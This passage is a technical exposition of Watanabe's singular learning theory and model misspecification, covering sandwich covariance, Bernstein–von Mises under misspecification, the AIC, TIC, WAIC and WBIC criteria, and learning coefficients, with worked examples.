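The two parameters are also hard to separate from a sample. Kariya and Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Bayesian Likelihood Ratio for Testing Homogeneity in Normal Mixture Models*, found that when b is very close to 0, the log-likelihood depends, to leading order, only on the product ab. A small group farther from 0 is then nearly indistinguishable from a larger group nearer to 0 with the same ab. Partly for this reason, the usual chi-squared threshold is wrong for testing whether a population has one group or two. Valid tests still exist. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) shows that classical theory covers hypotheses about the distribution itself, as long as the competing distributions are clearly separated.

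If the second group exists and is far from the first, both parameters are needed to describe the data. Each observation then shows which group it came from, and J approaches a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(a(1 − a)) for the share and a for the centre. With equal groups, these entries are 4 and 0.5, so the optimum is sharp.

In practice, the change from regular to singular is gradual. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the truth is still regular, but the curvature is about 0.34 in the steepest direction and 0.003 in the flattest. The usual normal approximation gives a standard error of 1/√(0.003n) in the flattest direction, which is about 0.6 even with 1,000 observations, although a only ranges from 0 to 1.

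*Regular and Singular Models*, a companion to the illustration above, plots posteriors for this truth on twelve simulated data sets at a time. At 1,000 observations the posteriors are still stretched and differ greatly from one another, whereas a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation gives a compact, rounded posterior at 50. The page attributes the stretching to a singular model whose posterior never becomes normal. *Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* better explains the same pattern at 100 observations. It treats this truth as regular, but too close to the line b = 0 to be distinguished from it with that sample. The true mean is 0.15, and with 1,000 observations its standard error is about 0.03, so the data usually rule out b = 0, but they still don't allow the share and the centre to be estimated separately with much precision.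 The illustration suggests that the regular theory would need a much larger sample, such as 10,000, which would reduce the standard error in the flattest direction to about 0.2.

The opposite holds for a model that is too simple, because every parameter affects the fit. Suppose the population has three equal groups centred at 0, 5 and 7. The mixture has only one curve to cover the last two groups, so the best fit puts that curve's centre, b, near 6 and its share at about two thirds. This fit is wrong, but changing either number makes it worse.

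### Where the rule fails

Redundancy does not always produce singularity. For example, the linear regression y = w1x1 + w2x2 + noise, with noise variance 1, is redundant if x2 has no influence on y. The extra loss from using coefficients w1 and w2 is half the average of ((w1 − w1*)x1 + w2x2)², where w1* is the true coefficient of x1. If neither input is an exact multiple of the other, this loss is zero only at w1 = w1* and w2 = 0, so the true distribution is realizable and regular. With uncorrelated inputs of mean square 1, setting w2 to 0.1 adds 0.005 nats to the loss, as an error in the normal mean did.

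An unneeded input adds only one parameter, its coefficient, which is zero under the true distribution. The mixture differs because an unneeded group adds two parameters, its share and its centre, and setting either to zero leaves the other undetermined.

If the two inputs are the same length in centimetres and in inches, the regression becomes singular, since weight can shift from one coefficient to the other without changing any prediction. This is the mildest form of singularity, because dropping one input leaves a regular model that makes the same predictions.

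Singularity also occurs without an unneeded component. In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, Watanabe fits 8 × 8 matrices with a product AB, where A has H columns and B has H rows. The true product has rank 2. With H = 2 the model has exactly the rank it needs, but the optimum is not unique, because replacing A by AG and B by G⁻¹B gives the same product for any invertible 2 × 2 matrix G. The choice of G accounts for four of the 32 dimensions of the parameter space. These four behave like the duplicated input, and the other 28 behave regularly. With H = 6, A can also have superfluous columns and B superfluous rows, which behave like the superfluous group in the mixture.

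A simple model can also be singular, when two of its members tie for the best fit. Suppose we fit a Cauchy distribution of fixed width 1 to data in two tight, equal clusters at −5 and 5. The model has no hidden parts, and its only parameter is the centre. The average log loss is almost a nat higher with the centre at 0 than with it near either cluster, and the best fit is tied between centres at about −4.9 and 4.9.

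A model can be too simple in one respect and redundant in another, although the rule treats these as alternatives. When the truth is N(0, ½), the mixture is too simple because its curves cannot be made narrower, so the truth is nonrealizable. The mixture is also redundant because its second group is unnecessary, so the truth is singular.

### Copies that differ only in their labels

If both groups in a mixture have free centres, exchanging them along with their shares does not change the distribution. In a neural network with one hidden layer, the same holds for exchanging hidden units, the intermediate quantities computed between input and output. Ten distinct units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, each with its own parameter setting. Taken literally, the definition of regularity would therefore exclude every true distribution in which the groups or units differ.

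Watanabe considers having several copies of the optimal parameter harmless when the loss curves upwards in every direction around each copy. The posterior has the same shape near each one, so the analysis can treat one copy as if it were the only one. *Thermodynamic Response Functions* makes the same distinction by saying that a parameter may be identifiable locally but not globally.

This reasoning requires the copies to be separate. In the equal mixture with means μ and −μ, if the true μ is 2, the loss has two sharp optima, at 2 and −2. As the true μ approaches 0, the optima move closer together, and when they meet at 0, the loss near 0 is proportional to μ⁴. Relabelling is harmless when the groups or hidden units are distinct, but it becomes part of a singularity when two of them coincide.

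### Why hidden structure leads to singularity

Besides neural networks and mixtures, Watanabe's lists of singular models include:

- hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and determines the distribution of each observation
- reduced-rank regression, which predicts several outputs using a matrix of coefficients of limited rank
- Boltzmann machines, which are networks of randomly switching units
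- Bayesian networks, which represent dependence between variables as a graph

Drton and Plummer go further and say that all the classical models with hidden variables are singular.

A learner can infer a hidden part of a model only from its effect on the observed data, and that effect usually depends on several parameters together. For example, a hidden unit might add c·tanh(bx) to a network's output, where tanh is an S-shaped function that is zero at zero. If the true distribution can be represented without this unit, setting either b or c to zero removes it and leaves the other free. These parameter values form the same pair of crossing lines as in the mixture. In a hidden Markov model, if two states produce observations with the same distribution, the probabilities of switching between them have no effect. In reduced-rank regression, a column of zeros in one factor makes the corresponding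 row of the other irrelevant.

The singular parameters are therefore the ones at which a complicated model reproduces a simpler one. Drton and Plummer note that a mixture of three groups has a degenerate Fisher matrix at every distribution that two groups can produce. To find out how many groups or hidden units the data require, a learner has to compare the model with its simpler versions, which are at its singular points. Watanabe concludes that a model designed to extract hidden structure naturally becomes singular.

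Evidence from large neural networks suggests that the case in the last cell of the table may be common. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, reports that the matrix of second derivatives near a trained deep network's parameters generally has a rank far below the number of parameters. Training may not reach an optimal parameter, so this does not measure J directly, but it suggests that a network can be flat in most directions even when, as with text, no setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution.

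## When the truth lies outside a regular model

When a model is wrong but regular, a single parameter w0 still has the lowest expected loss. The normal-mean model with true variance 4 is an example. Maximum likelihood and Bayesian learning both approach w0 as the data accumulate, with errors that shrink like 1/√n, as they would in a correct model. But the usual formulas for error bars can be badly wrong, and so can the usual estimate of how far the training loss falls below the loss on new data.

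### How much the estimate varies

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked how the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ behaves without the assumption that the model contains the truth. Under fairly general conditions, ŵ still converges to w0. Robert Berk and Peter Huber had each studied the question in the 1960s, Berk from a Bayesian perspective.

How much ŵ varies around w0 follows from a short expansion. The gradient of the training loss L̂ is zero at ŵ, so

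0 = ∇L̂(ŵ) ≈ ∇L̂(w0) + J(ŵ − w0), and therefore ŵ − w0 ≈ −J⁻¹∇L̂(w0)

The term ∇L̂(w0) is an average of n independent gradients, one for each observation. These gradients have mean zero, because w0 minimizes the expected loss, and covariance matrix I. Their average has covariance I/n, and multiplying by J⁻¹ on both sides gives

covariance of ŵ ≈ J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, and I is the matrix in the middle. It measures how much the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameter varies from one observation to the next.

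When the model is correct, I = J, and the sandwich formula simplifies to the textbook formula J⁻¹/n. When the truth lies outside the model, I and J generally differ. In the normal-mean model with true variance 4, for example, I is four times J. The sandwich formula then gives 4/n for the variance of the fitted mean, which is the variance of a sample average, while the textbook formula gives 1/n.

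Economists mostly use the sandwich for regressions whose noise is larger for some observations than for others. Suppose y follows a straight line in x, x is standard normal, and the noise has standard deviation |x|, but the learner assumes a constant noise variance. The average noise variance is 1, so the textbook formula gives 1/n for the variance of the estimated slope. The sandwich gives 3/n, because the noisiest observations lie far from the centre, where they have the most influence on the estimate. A nominal 95% interval from the textbook formula contains the true slope in only 74% of large samples.

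### How wide the posterior is

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the posterior of a regular model in large samples. If the truth is realizable, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at ŵ with covariance J⁻¹/n, which is also the covariance of ŵ across samples. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, therefore contains the true parameter in about 95% of samples.

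Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version of the theorem for models that do not contain the true distribution. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred at ŵ with covariance J⁻¹/n, but the covariance of ŵ itself is J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n. The credible interval is therefore centred correctly but generally has the wrong width.

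The reason is visible in Bayes' rule. The posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL̂(w)), and near its minimum the training loss is approximately

L̂(w) ≈ L̂(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀJ(w − ŵ)

Only the curvature J affects the posterior's width. A Bayesian learner sees one sample and uses the model to estimate how much other samples would have differed. In the normal-mean model, that estimate is off by a factor of four.

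The theorem requires a prior density that is continuous and positive around w0, and a posterior that concentrates there at the rate 1/√n. The expected loss must have a second-order expansion at w0, but the log-likelihood of a single observation does not have to. The theorem therefore covers a model of Laplace distributions with unknown centre, even though each log density has a sharp corner.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the result with the normal-mean model. Under a very broad prior, the 95% credible interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96/√n. When the true variance is 4, the sample mean has a standard error of 2/√n, so the interval contains w0 only if the sample mean falls within 0.98 standard errors of it, which happens in 67% of samples. With 100 observations, the interval extends 0.196 either side of the sample mean, but a correct interval would extend 0.392. More data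 shrinks both intervals by the same proportion, so the coverage stays at 67%. If the true variance were ¼ instead, the interval would be twice as wide as necessary and would contain w0 more than 99.9% of the time. Depending on the true variance, the coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

A single posterior can also have the right width for one parameter and the wrong width for another. This happens when the normal model has an unknown mean and variance and the data come from a Laplace distribution. *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (Kitagawa, 2025) derives the matrices for this case. Calculated from them, the ratio of correct to posterior variance is 1 for the mean and 2.5 for the variance. A 95% credible interval for the mean is accurate because the fitted variance matches the data, but one for the variance covers its target only about 78%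 of the time. Raising the likelihood to a power below one would widen both intervals, so correcting the interval for the variance would make the interval for the mean too wide.

Similar errors affect hierarchical models, in which each group of observations has its own parameters, drawn from a common distribution. The 2023 paper *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* finds that these models' credible sets can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution.

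### Testing whether I equals J

White also used the relation between I and J to test whether a model is correct. If estimates of the two matrices from the sample differ by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong. For the normal-mean model, the test checks whether the sample variance is close to 1. With 100 observations from a correct model, the sample variance differs from 1 by more than about 0.28 only 5% of the time, so the test would easily detect a true variance of 4.

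Passing the test does not show that the truth is realizable. A Laplace distribution with variance 1 is 0.072 nats from the nearest member of the normal-mean model, yet I and J are both 1, so more data would not help the test detect the misspecification. The credible interval for the mean is still correct in this case. The test checks whether the usual error bars are right, which is often what the analyst wanted to know.

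In larger models the comparison involves d(d + 1)/2 pairs of entries, and the test becomes unstable. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016) report in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* that for many years few people used the test outside linear regression. They derived a family of tests that compare selected functions of the two matrices, and simulated some of them on logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. All the simulated tests worked well in the larger samples, and those that made fewer comparisons and used the third derivatives of the log-likelihood worked better.

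### Loss on new data

The same two matrices determine how well the learner predicts. In the *Equations of States* paper, Watanabe derives the average losses in terms of two constants:

λ = d/2 and ν = tr(IJ⁻¹)/2

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the truth is realizable and regular, I = J and both constants equal d/2. For any regular truth, leaving out terms that shrink faster than 1/n, the averages over samples are:

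| | Training loss | Generalization loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | L0 − ν/n | L0 + ν/n |
| Bayesian predictive distribution | L0 + (λ − 2ν)/n | L0 + λ/n |

The maximum likelihood row follows from the sandwich covariance, J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n. On fresh data, the loss at ŵ exceeds the loss at w0 by ½(ŵ − w0)ᵀJ(ŵ − w0), which averages tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2n), or ν/n, under this covariance. The training loss has nearly the same curvature around its minimum ŵ, so it is lower at ŵ than at w0 by the same amount.

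For the Bayesian row, let f(x, w) = log(p(x|w0)/p(x|w)) be the extra log loss from predicting x with w instead of w0. The predictive distribution gives x a density of p(x|w0) times the posterior average of exp(−f). Since f is small near w0, a second-order expansion of the exponential and the logarithm gives

extra loss at x ≈ (posterior mean of f) − ½(posterior variance of f)

A parameter w drawn from the posterior differs from w0 because the posterior's centre ŵ differs from w0 and because w differs from ŵ. The average of (w − w0)(w − w0)ᵀ is therefore J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n + J⁻¹/n. Multiplying by J and taking half the trace gives the average of the first term, ν/n + d/(2n). The variance of f at x is about gᵀJ⁻¹g/n, where g is the gradient of log p(x|w0), and its average over x is tr(IJ⁻¹)/n. Half of that is ν/n, which cancels the contribution of the error in ŵ and leaves d/(2n), whatever the value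 of I.

If a learner predicts with a single parameter drawn from the posterior instead of averaging, this cancellation does not occur and the average loss is L0 + (λ + ν)/n.

In the normal-mean model with true variance 4, λ = ½ and ν = 2. Maximum likelihood has an average excess loss of 2/n over L0, the Bayesian predictive distribution has 1/(2n), and a single posterior draw has 2.5/n. With a flat prior, the Bayesian figure can be checked without any approximation. The predictive distribution is normal with the sample mean x̄ as its centre and variance 1 + 1/n. Its expected loss on a truth with mean 0 and variance v is

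½ log(2π(1 + 1/n)) + (v + x̄²)/(2(1 + 1/n))

The average of x̄² is v/n, so the second term averages v/2. The excess over L0 is ½ log(1 + 1/n), or about 1/(2n), which does not depend on the true variance v.

Bayesian averaging helps here because it widens curves that are too narrow. When the true variance is below 1, the curves are already too wide, so averaging makes the predictions worse. For a true variance of ¼, maximum likelihood has an excess of 1/(8n), against 1/(2n) for the Bayesian predictive distribution. In general, the Bayesian predictive distribution does better than maximum likelihood when tr(IJ⁻¹) exceeds d, and worse when it is below d. Watanabe concludes that neither method is always better when the truth lies outside the model.

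With 100 observations and a true variance of 4, the excess is 0.02 nats for maximum likelihood and 0.005 for the Bayesian learner. Both are small compared with the approximation error of 0.807 nats.

### Correcting the training loss

The table shows that the average gap between training and generalization loss is 2ν/n, or tr(IJ⁻¹)/n, for both methods. A learner can therefore estimate the generalization loss by adding this quantity to the training loss, without holding out any data.

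Akaike's information criterion (AIC), from the early 1970s, adds d/n, which is right when I = J. Software usually reports AIC as minus twice the log-likelihood plus 2d, which is the same quantity multiplied by 2n. Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC), from 1976, adds tr(IJ⁻¹)/n, with both matrices estimated from the sample.

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) corrects the Bayesian training loss and requires no matrices. For each observation, the learner computes the log probability that each of many posterior draws assigns to it, and takes the variance across the draws. The sum of these variances over the sample is V, and WAIC adds V/n. On average V approaches 2ν, which gives the relation

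average generalization loss ≈ average training loss + (average of V)/n

Watanabe calls this an equation of state, a term from physics, because the same relation holds for different truths, models and priors.

For the normal-mean model with true variance 4, the averages come out as follows. Each entry is a difference from L0, multiplied by n.

| | Training loss | Correction | Corrected loss | Generalization loss |
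|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood with AIC | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Maximum likelihood with TIC | −2 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Bayesian prediction with WAIC | −3.5 | +4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

AIC's correction is a quarter of the size it should be. This matters most when the learner uses AIC to choose between models. Suppose the alternative model fixes the mean at 0, its true value. Freeing the mean lowers the training loss by x̄²/2, and a learner using AIC chooses the free mean whenever this reduction exceeds 1/n. That happens in 48% of samples, compared with 16% if the true variance were 1. Under TIC, the reduction must exceed about 4/n, which brings the rate back to about 16%.

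Physicists who simulate the strong nuclear force on a grid meet the same problem when they fit curves to their results using a simplified covariance for the errors. *Towards fully bayesian analyses in Lattice QCD* (2023) points out that AIC does not apply to such fits, even if the curve is right. If the analyst understates every error variance and covariance by a factor β, the TIC correction is β times the number of parameters. With one parameter and β = 4, this gives the correction of 4 in the table.

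TIC's weakness is having to estimate I and J. Kitagawa measured the consequences by fitting a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance to simulated data. For Laplace data, the correct penalty, before division by n, approaches 3.5 as the sample grows, while AIC always uses 2. With 25 observations, the correct penalty was 3.87, but TIC's estimate averaged 2.59. With 1,600 observations, the correct penalty was 3.50 and TIC's estimate averaged 3.47. The estimate depends on the fourth power of deviations from the mean, which comes mostly from rare large values that small samples tend to miss. For normal data, where AIC's assumption holds, TIC was slightly less accurate than AIC. With 25 observations, TIC's estimate averaged 1.88, while the correct penalty was 2.27.

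So AIC's fixed penalty has some advantage in small samples. *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) recommends TIC's estimator for choosing between models only if the data set is fairly large and the candidates are clearly separated in KL divergence. *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning* (2020) reports that TIC has never been widely used, and that nobody knows whether it or AIC is optimal for wrong models in general. But theorems show that when AIC is used to choose the variables in a regression or the number of past values in a time series model, the selected model predicts as well as possible in large samples, even if every candidate is wrong.

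WAIC and TIC are nearly equal when the model is regular and the sample is large. In the normal-mean model, TIC's estimated penalty is the sample variance, and WAIC's penalty, V, is the sample variance plus 1/(2n). With 100 observations from the normal truth with variance 4, both penalties typically differ from the ideal value of 4 by about 0.6, but they differ from each other by only 0.005. Watanabe proves more generally that each penalty has an error of order 1/√n and that the difference between them is of order 1/n.

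All three corrections are right only on average. In the normal-mean model, when the sample mean x̄ happens to lie far from 0, the fitted curve does unusually badly on new data. Its training loss is x̄²/2 below that of w0, so this gap is also unusually large, while the correction stays near 4/n. Other things being equal, the corrected loss is therefore lowest for the samples that produce the worst fits. The criteria are useful for comparing models, but a learner cannot use them to detect whether a particular sample is misleading.

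AIC, TIC and WAIC also cover different problems. AIC's derivation requires a realizable, regular truth, though the formula still works when tr(IJ⁻¹) happens to equal d. TIC covers every regular truth, but at a singular one J may not be invertible. WAIC covers regular truths and realizable singular ones, for which λ can be smaller than d/2. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) computes an approximate TIC for neural networks by replacing the matrices with their diagonals, but the theorem for regular truths does not guarantee that the result is correct.

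### Whether the closest parameter is worth estimating

A correct interval around w0 is useful only to someone who wants to know w0, and the statistician David Freedman doubted that many people do. In *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012), he argues that if a model is nearly correct, the ordinary standard errors are nearly correct too, and the sandwich estimator adds little. If the model is badly wrong, he argues, the sandwich estimator may give better error bars, but for a parameter that probably means nothing except as a description of the data.

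King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, criticize common practice in the social sciences on this point. When the sandwich and ordinary standard errors diverge, they write, it takes "considerable optimism" to assume that the misspecification has biased nothing else. They argue that researchers should treat the divergence as a sign that the model needs fixing.

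Freedman's two alternatives leave out models that are badly wrong in one respect and right in another. In the regression with unequal noise, the assumed noise distribution is wrong, but w0 contains the true slope and the sandwich gives a valid interval for it. In the normal-mean model, w0 is the population mean whatever the shape of the true distribution, and people want to know the population mean whether or not they assume normality. White claimed only that the limit of the estimate may or may not be the quantity of interest.

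The objection is stronger when the parameter gets its meaning from the model. Suppose y = x² exactly and the learner fits a straight line. The best slope is 1 if x is uniform between 0 and 1, 3 if x is uniform between 1 and 2, and 0 if x is uniform between −1 and 1. Two researchers studying the same relation could report precise, valid and incompatible slopes because they sampled different inputs. The fitted slope also varies between samples from the same input distribution, although y has no noise. Its standard error is about 0.03 for 100 inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

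In *Models as Approximations*, Andreas Buja and colleagues accept all this but keep the slope. They redefine it as a summary of the joint distribution of x and y, which exists whether or not the relation is straight, and recommend the sandwich estimator or a bootstrap (refitting the line to resampled pairs of x and y) for its error bars. This makes the interval meaningful, but the slope describes only one population. A policymaker who wants to know how changing x would affect y, or what the slope would be in another population, needs further assumptions.

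Even as a summary, w0 may not be the one the researcher would have chosen. As Jewson notes, the parameter closest in KL divergence is sensitive to outliers. Suppose we draw 10,000 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and replace one in a hundred with 100. The best parameter of the normal-mean model moves from 0 to 1, and the sandwich gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 around it. If the hundreds are typing errors, the interval is correct but the parameter it estimates is useless. If the values are profits on contracts and the hundreds are real, the owner of the contracts needs the average of 1.

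The sandwich estimator also leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The normal-mean model's 95% range for a single new observation extends about 1.96 either side of the fitted mean. When the true variance is 4, that range contains only about 67% of new observations, however large the sample and however the analyst computes the standard error of the mean.

In *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), Andrew Gelman prefers to model unequal variances and clusters of related observations directly, though he grants that sandwich errors can help the many researchers who don't want to. His approach works for the normal-mean model, where making the variance a second parameter brings the truth inside the model, removes the 0.807 nats of approximation error, and gives the credible interval for the mean its correct width. If the data are Laplace, the same change corrects the interval for the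 mean but leaves the one for the variance too narrow, so the analyst must again choose between enlarging the model and using sandwich errors.

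## When the truth lies inside a redundant model

In a regular model, each parameter adds about 1/(2n) nats to the average loss of Bayesian prediction, so d parameters add about d/(2n). If the truth is realizable but singular, this estimate is too high. The two-group mixture has two parameters, but when the truth is the single group N(0, 1), together they add at most about as much loss as one parameter in a regular model. Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which depends on the truth and the prior as well as on the model.

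### Volume instead of parameter count

Let K(w) = L(w) − L0 be the extra expected loss, in nats, from using w instead of an optimal parameter. When the true distribution q is realizable, K(w) is the KL divergence from q to p(x|w). Let V(ε) be the probability that a parameter drawn from the prior has K(w) ≤ ε.

In the normal-mean model with true mean 0, K(μ) = μ²/2, so the means that qualify lie within √(2ε) of 0 and V(ε) is proportional to ε^(1/2). With d parameters and a regular optimum, the qualifying region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, and V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives the general law for small ε:

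V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, the learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. If the truth is regular, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

For the mixture with truth N(0, 1), K is about a²b²/2 near the point where the two lines of optimal parameters cross. Suppose this holds exactly for a between 0 and 1 and b between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior. Then K ≤ ε when |ab| ≤ t, where t = √(2ε), and the parameters satisfying this make up a fraction t + t log(1/t) of the rectangle. Since t is proportional to ε^(1/2) and the logarithm appears once, λ = ½ and m = 2, whereas d/2 = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the fraction is 7.4%. If K were instead half the squared distance from a single interior point, the fraction would be only 0.03%.

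Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that λ is below d/2 whenever the optimal parameters form a set of positive dimension, such as a line. It can also be below d/2 when the optimum is a single point. For example, in the equal mixture with means μ and −μ, K is about μ⁴/4 when the true μ is 0, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼.

The coefficient λ can jump when the true distribution changes slightly. For a two-group mixture with both centres free, which has three parameters, λ is 3/2 if the true distribution has two distinct groups and 3/4 if it has one. This explains why, in Drton and Plummer's simulation, the data's probability declined only half as much when the data came from a single normal distribution.

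### How to compute λ

Watanabe defines λ using a function of a complex number z, the zeta function of the model:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior density. When z is negative, the integrand is infinite at the optimal parameters, and the integral stays finite only if little of the prior lies near them. As z decreases from zero, the integral first diverges at z = −λ, and the order of that divergence is m. For the mixture on its rectangle, the integral is 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)², which diverges at z = −½. The square gives m = 2. Takio and Suzuki work out the normal-mean model with a uniform prior from −1 to 1, for which the denominator is 2z + 1 without the square, so λ = ½ and m = 1.

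These integrals are easy because K is a product of powers. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved a theorem, called resolution of singularities, which implies that suitable coordinates can always bring K into this form. The new coordinates u1, …, ud may have to come in several overlapping patches. In each patch, K becomes a product of powers uj^(2kj), and the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume becomes proportional to a product of powers |uj|^hj. Each coordinate with kj above zero then has a ratio

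(hj + 1)/(2kj)

The smallest ratio in any patch is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share it in one patch.

For K = a² + b², we can set a = u and b = uv. Then K = u²(1 + v²), the volume factor is |u|, and the ratio for u is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2, as it should. Watanabe's 2012 paper resolves a three-parameter neural network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Replacing c by s = ab + c turns this into s² + a²b⁴. The parameter s contributes ½, as an ordinary parameter does, and the term a²b⁴ contributes ¼ because b is raised to the fourth power. So λ = ¾, half of d/2.

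Hironaka's theorem guarantees that such coordinates exist, but finding them is often impractical. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that always finds λ exactly when K is a polynomial in two parameters. The algorithm plots the powers in each term of K as a point, so that a²b² becomes (2, 2), and draws the lower-left boundary of the points. In suitable coordinates, if the boundary crosses the diagonal at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For the regression with a duplicated input, K is proportional to (w1 + w2)². The plot incorrectly gives λ = 1 in the original coordinates, but gives the correct value, ½, when w1 + w2 is used as a coordinate. The paper also applies the algorithm to networks whose layers all use the same weights and raise their inputs to a power, and reports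 that λ can fall as the number of layers grows.

### Free energy and prediction error

The Bayesian free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together assign to the sample:

F = −log ∫ p(X1|w) × … × p(Xn|w) φ(w) dw

Parameters whose extra loss is well above 1/n fit n observations much worse than w0 and add little to this integral. Those with an extra loss below about 1/n fit nearly as well as w0, and their prior probability is V(1/n). The integral is therefore roughly the likelihood of w0 times n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion:

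F = nL̂(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded as n grows

The result also holds when the true distribution lies outside the model in the regular case and, under a further condition, in some singular cases. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, uses (d/2) log n as the complexity term. For the mixture with 1,000 observations from N(0, 1), this term is 6.9 nats, while the correct terms total 1.5 nats. Ignoring bounded terms, BIC therefore understates the probability of the data under the mixture by a factor of about 200.

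The free energy also determines the prediction error. The predictive density of the next observation is the probability of all n + 1 observations divided by the probability of the first n, so its log loss is the increase in F. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) points out that this relation holds on average at every sample size. The main term, λ log n, grows by about λ/n with the next observation. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2018) proves that the excess loss of Bayesian prediction is λ/n for realizable truths, including singular ones. A multiplicity m above 1 lowers this loss by about (m − 1)/(n log n).

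Watanabe checked this on reduced-rank regression with six inputs and six outputs, where the true coefficient matrix has rank 3. The model writes the matrix as a product BA with inner dimension H, and has 12H parameters. With 500 observations, the results were:

| H | d/2 | λ | λ/500 | Simulated excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
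| 6 | 36 | 17 | 0.034 | 0.035 |

With H = 6, the product BA can be any 6 × 6 matrix. Ordinary regression with 36 free coefficients contains the same distributions and is regular, with λ = 18. The product form has twice as many parameters but a slightly smaller error, because a smooth prior on A and B puts more weight near low-rank matrices than a smooth prior on the 36 coefficients.

### Averaging and maximizing

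Maximum likelihood lacks this advantage. Suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and the mixture's second centre b may lie anywhere in a wide range. For a fixed b, the learner chooses only the share a. In large samples, the best share lowers the total training loss by Z²/2 if Z is positive, where Z is approximately standard normal. If Z is negative, the best share is zero and the loss does not fall. For centres several units apart, the values of Z depend on different observations and are therefore nearly independent. Maximum likelihood selects the centre with the largest Z.

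If the range holds ten such independent chances, the training loss falls by 1.4 nats on average, and with a hundred it falls by 3.2. In a regular model with two parameters, the average fall would be d/2 = 1 nat. In the large-sample limit, the fitted distribution's excess loss on new data, multiplied by n, equals this fall. With a hundred chances, maximum likelihood therefore has an average excess loss of about 3.2/n, compared with at most about 0.5/n for Bayesian prediction. Bayesian prediction does better because it averages the centre that happens to fit the sample best with all the parameters near the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which predict almost exactly N(0, 1).

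When the parameter set is unbounded, the maximum likelihood estimate may not exist. Watanabe gives the example of fitting y = a sin(bx) plus noise when y does not depend on x. By increasing b, the learner can bring the wave as close as desired to the data points, so the likelihood never reaches a maximum.

The Bayesian advantage requires a prior with positive density at the singular parameters. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, is zero there, and under it λ is at least d/2. Watanabe recommends Jeffreys' prior for identifying a true model of finite size, because it penalizes redundant models more heavily, but not when every finite model is wrong.

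### Estimating the free energy without knowing the truth

The expansion of F cannot be applied directly to real data because λ depends on the unknown truth. One standard method computes the integral numerically, but it needs a separate simulation for each of many modified posteriors. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) needs only one simulation. The learner raises the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n, which is 0.16 for 500 observations, and combines it with the prior to get a flatter posterior. WBIC is the average of the total training loss nL̂(w) over this posterior.

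The power β = 1/log n works because it makes the average of nK(w) equal to λ log n, the main complexity term in F. The flatter posterior weights each parameter by roughly exp(−nβK(w)). When V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the average of nβK(w) under these weights is λ, and dividing by β gives λ log n. For a regular truth, the difference between WBIC and BIC vanishes as n grows.

In Watanabe's test on the reduced-rank model, WBIC was lowest at the correct rank, 3, in all 100 simulated data sets of 500 observations. On average, it was 6.8 nats higher at rank 4 than at rank 3, and 3,018 nats higher at rank 2, which cannot represent the true distribution. BIC's penalty would increase by 37 nats for each extra unit of rank.

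Comparing the average loss at two values of β gives an estimate of λ. In the same experiment, the estimates averaged 13.44, 14.69, 15.74 and 16.53 for H from 3 to 6, close to the exact values in the table. Takio and Suzuki instead subtract the total Bayesian training loss from WBIC and divide by log n, and report less bias and variance in simulations. Both estimates converge to λ, but the guaranteed bound on their error shrinks only at the rate 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand observations to a million reduces it by 29%.

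### Learning coefficients of neural networks

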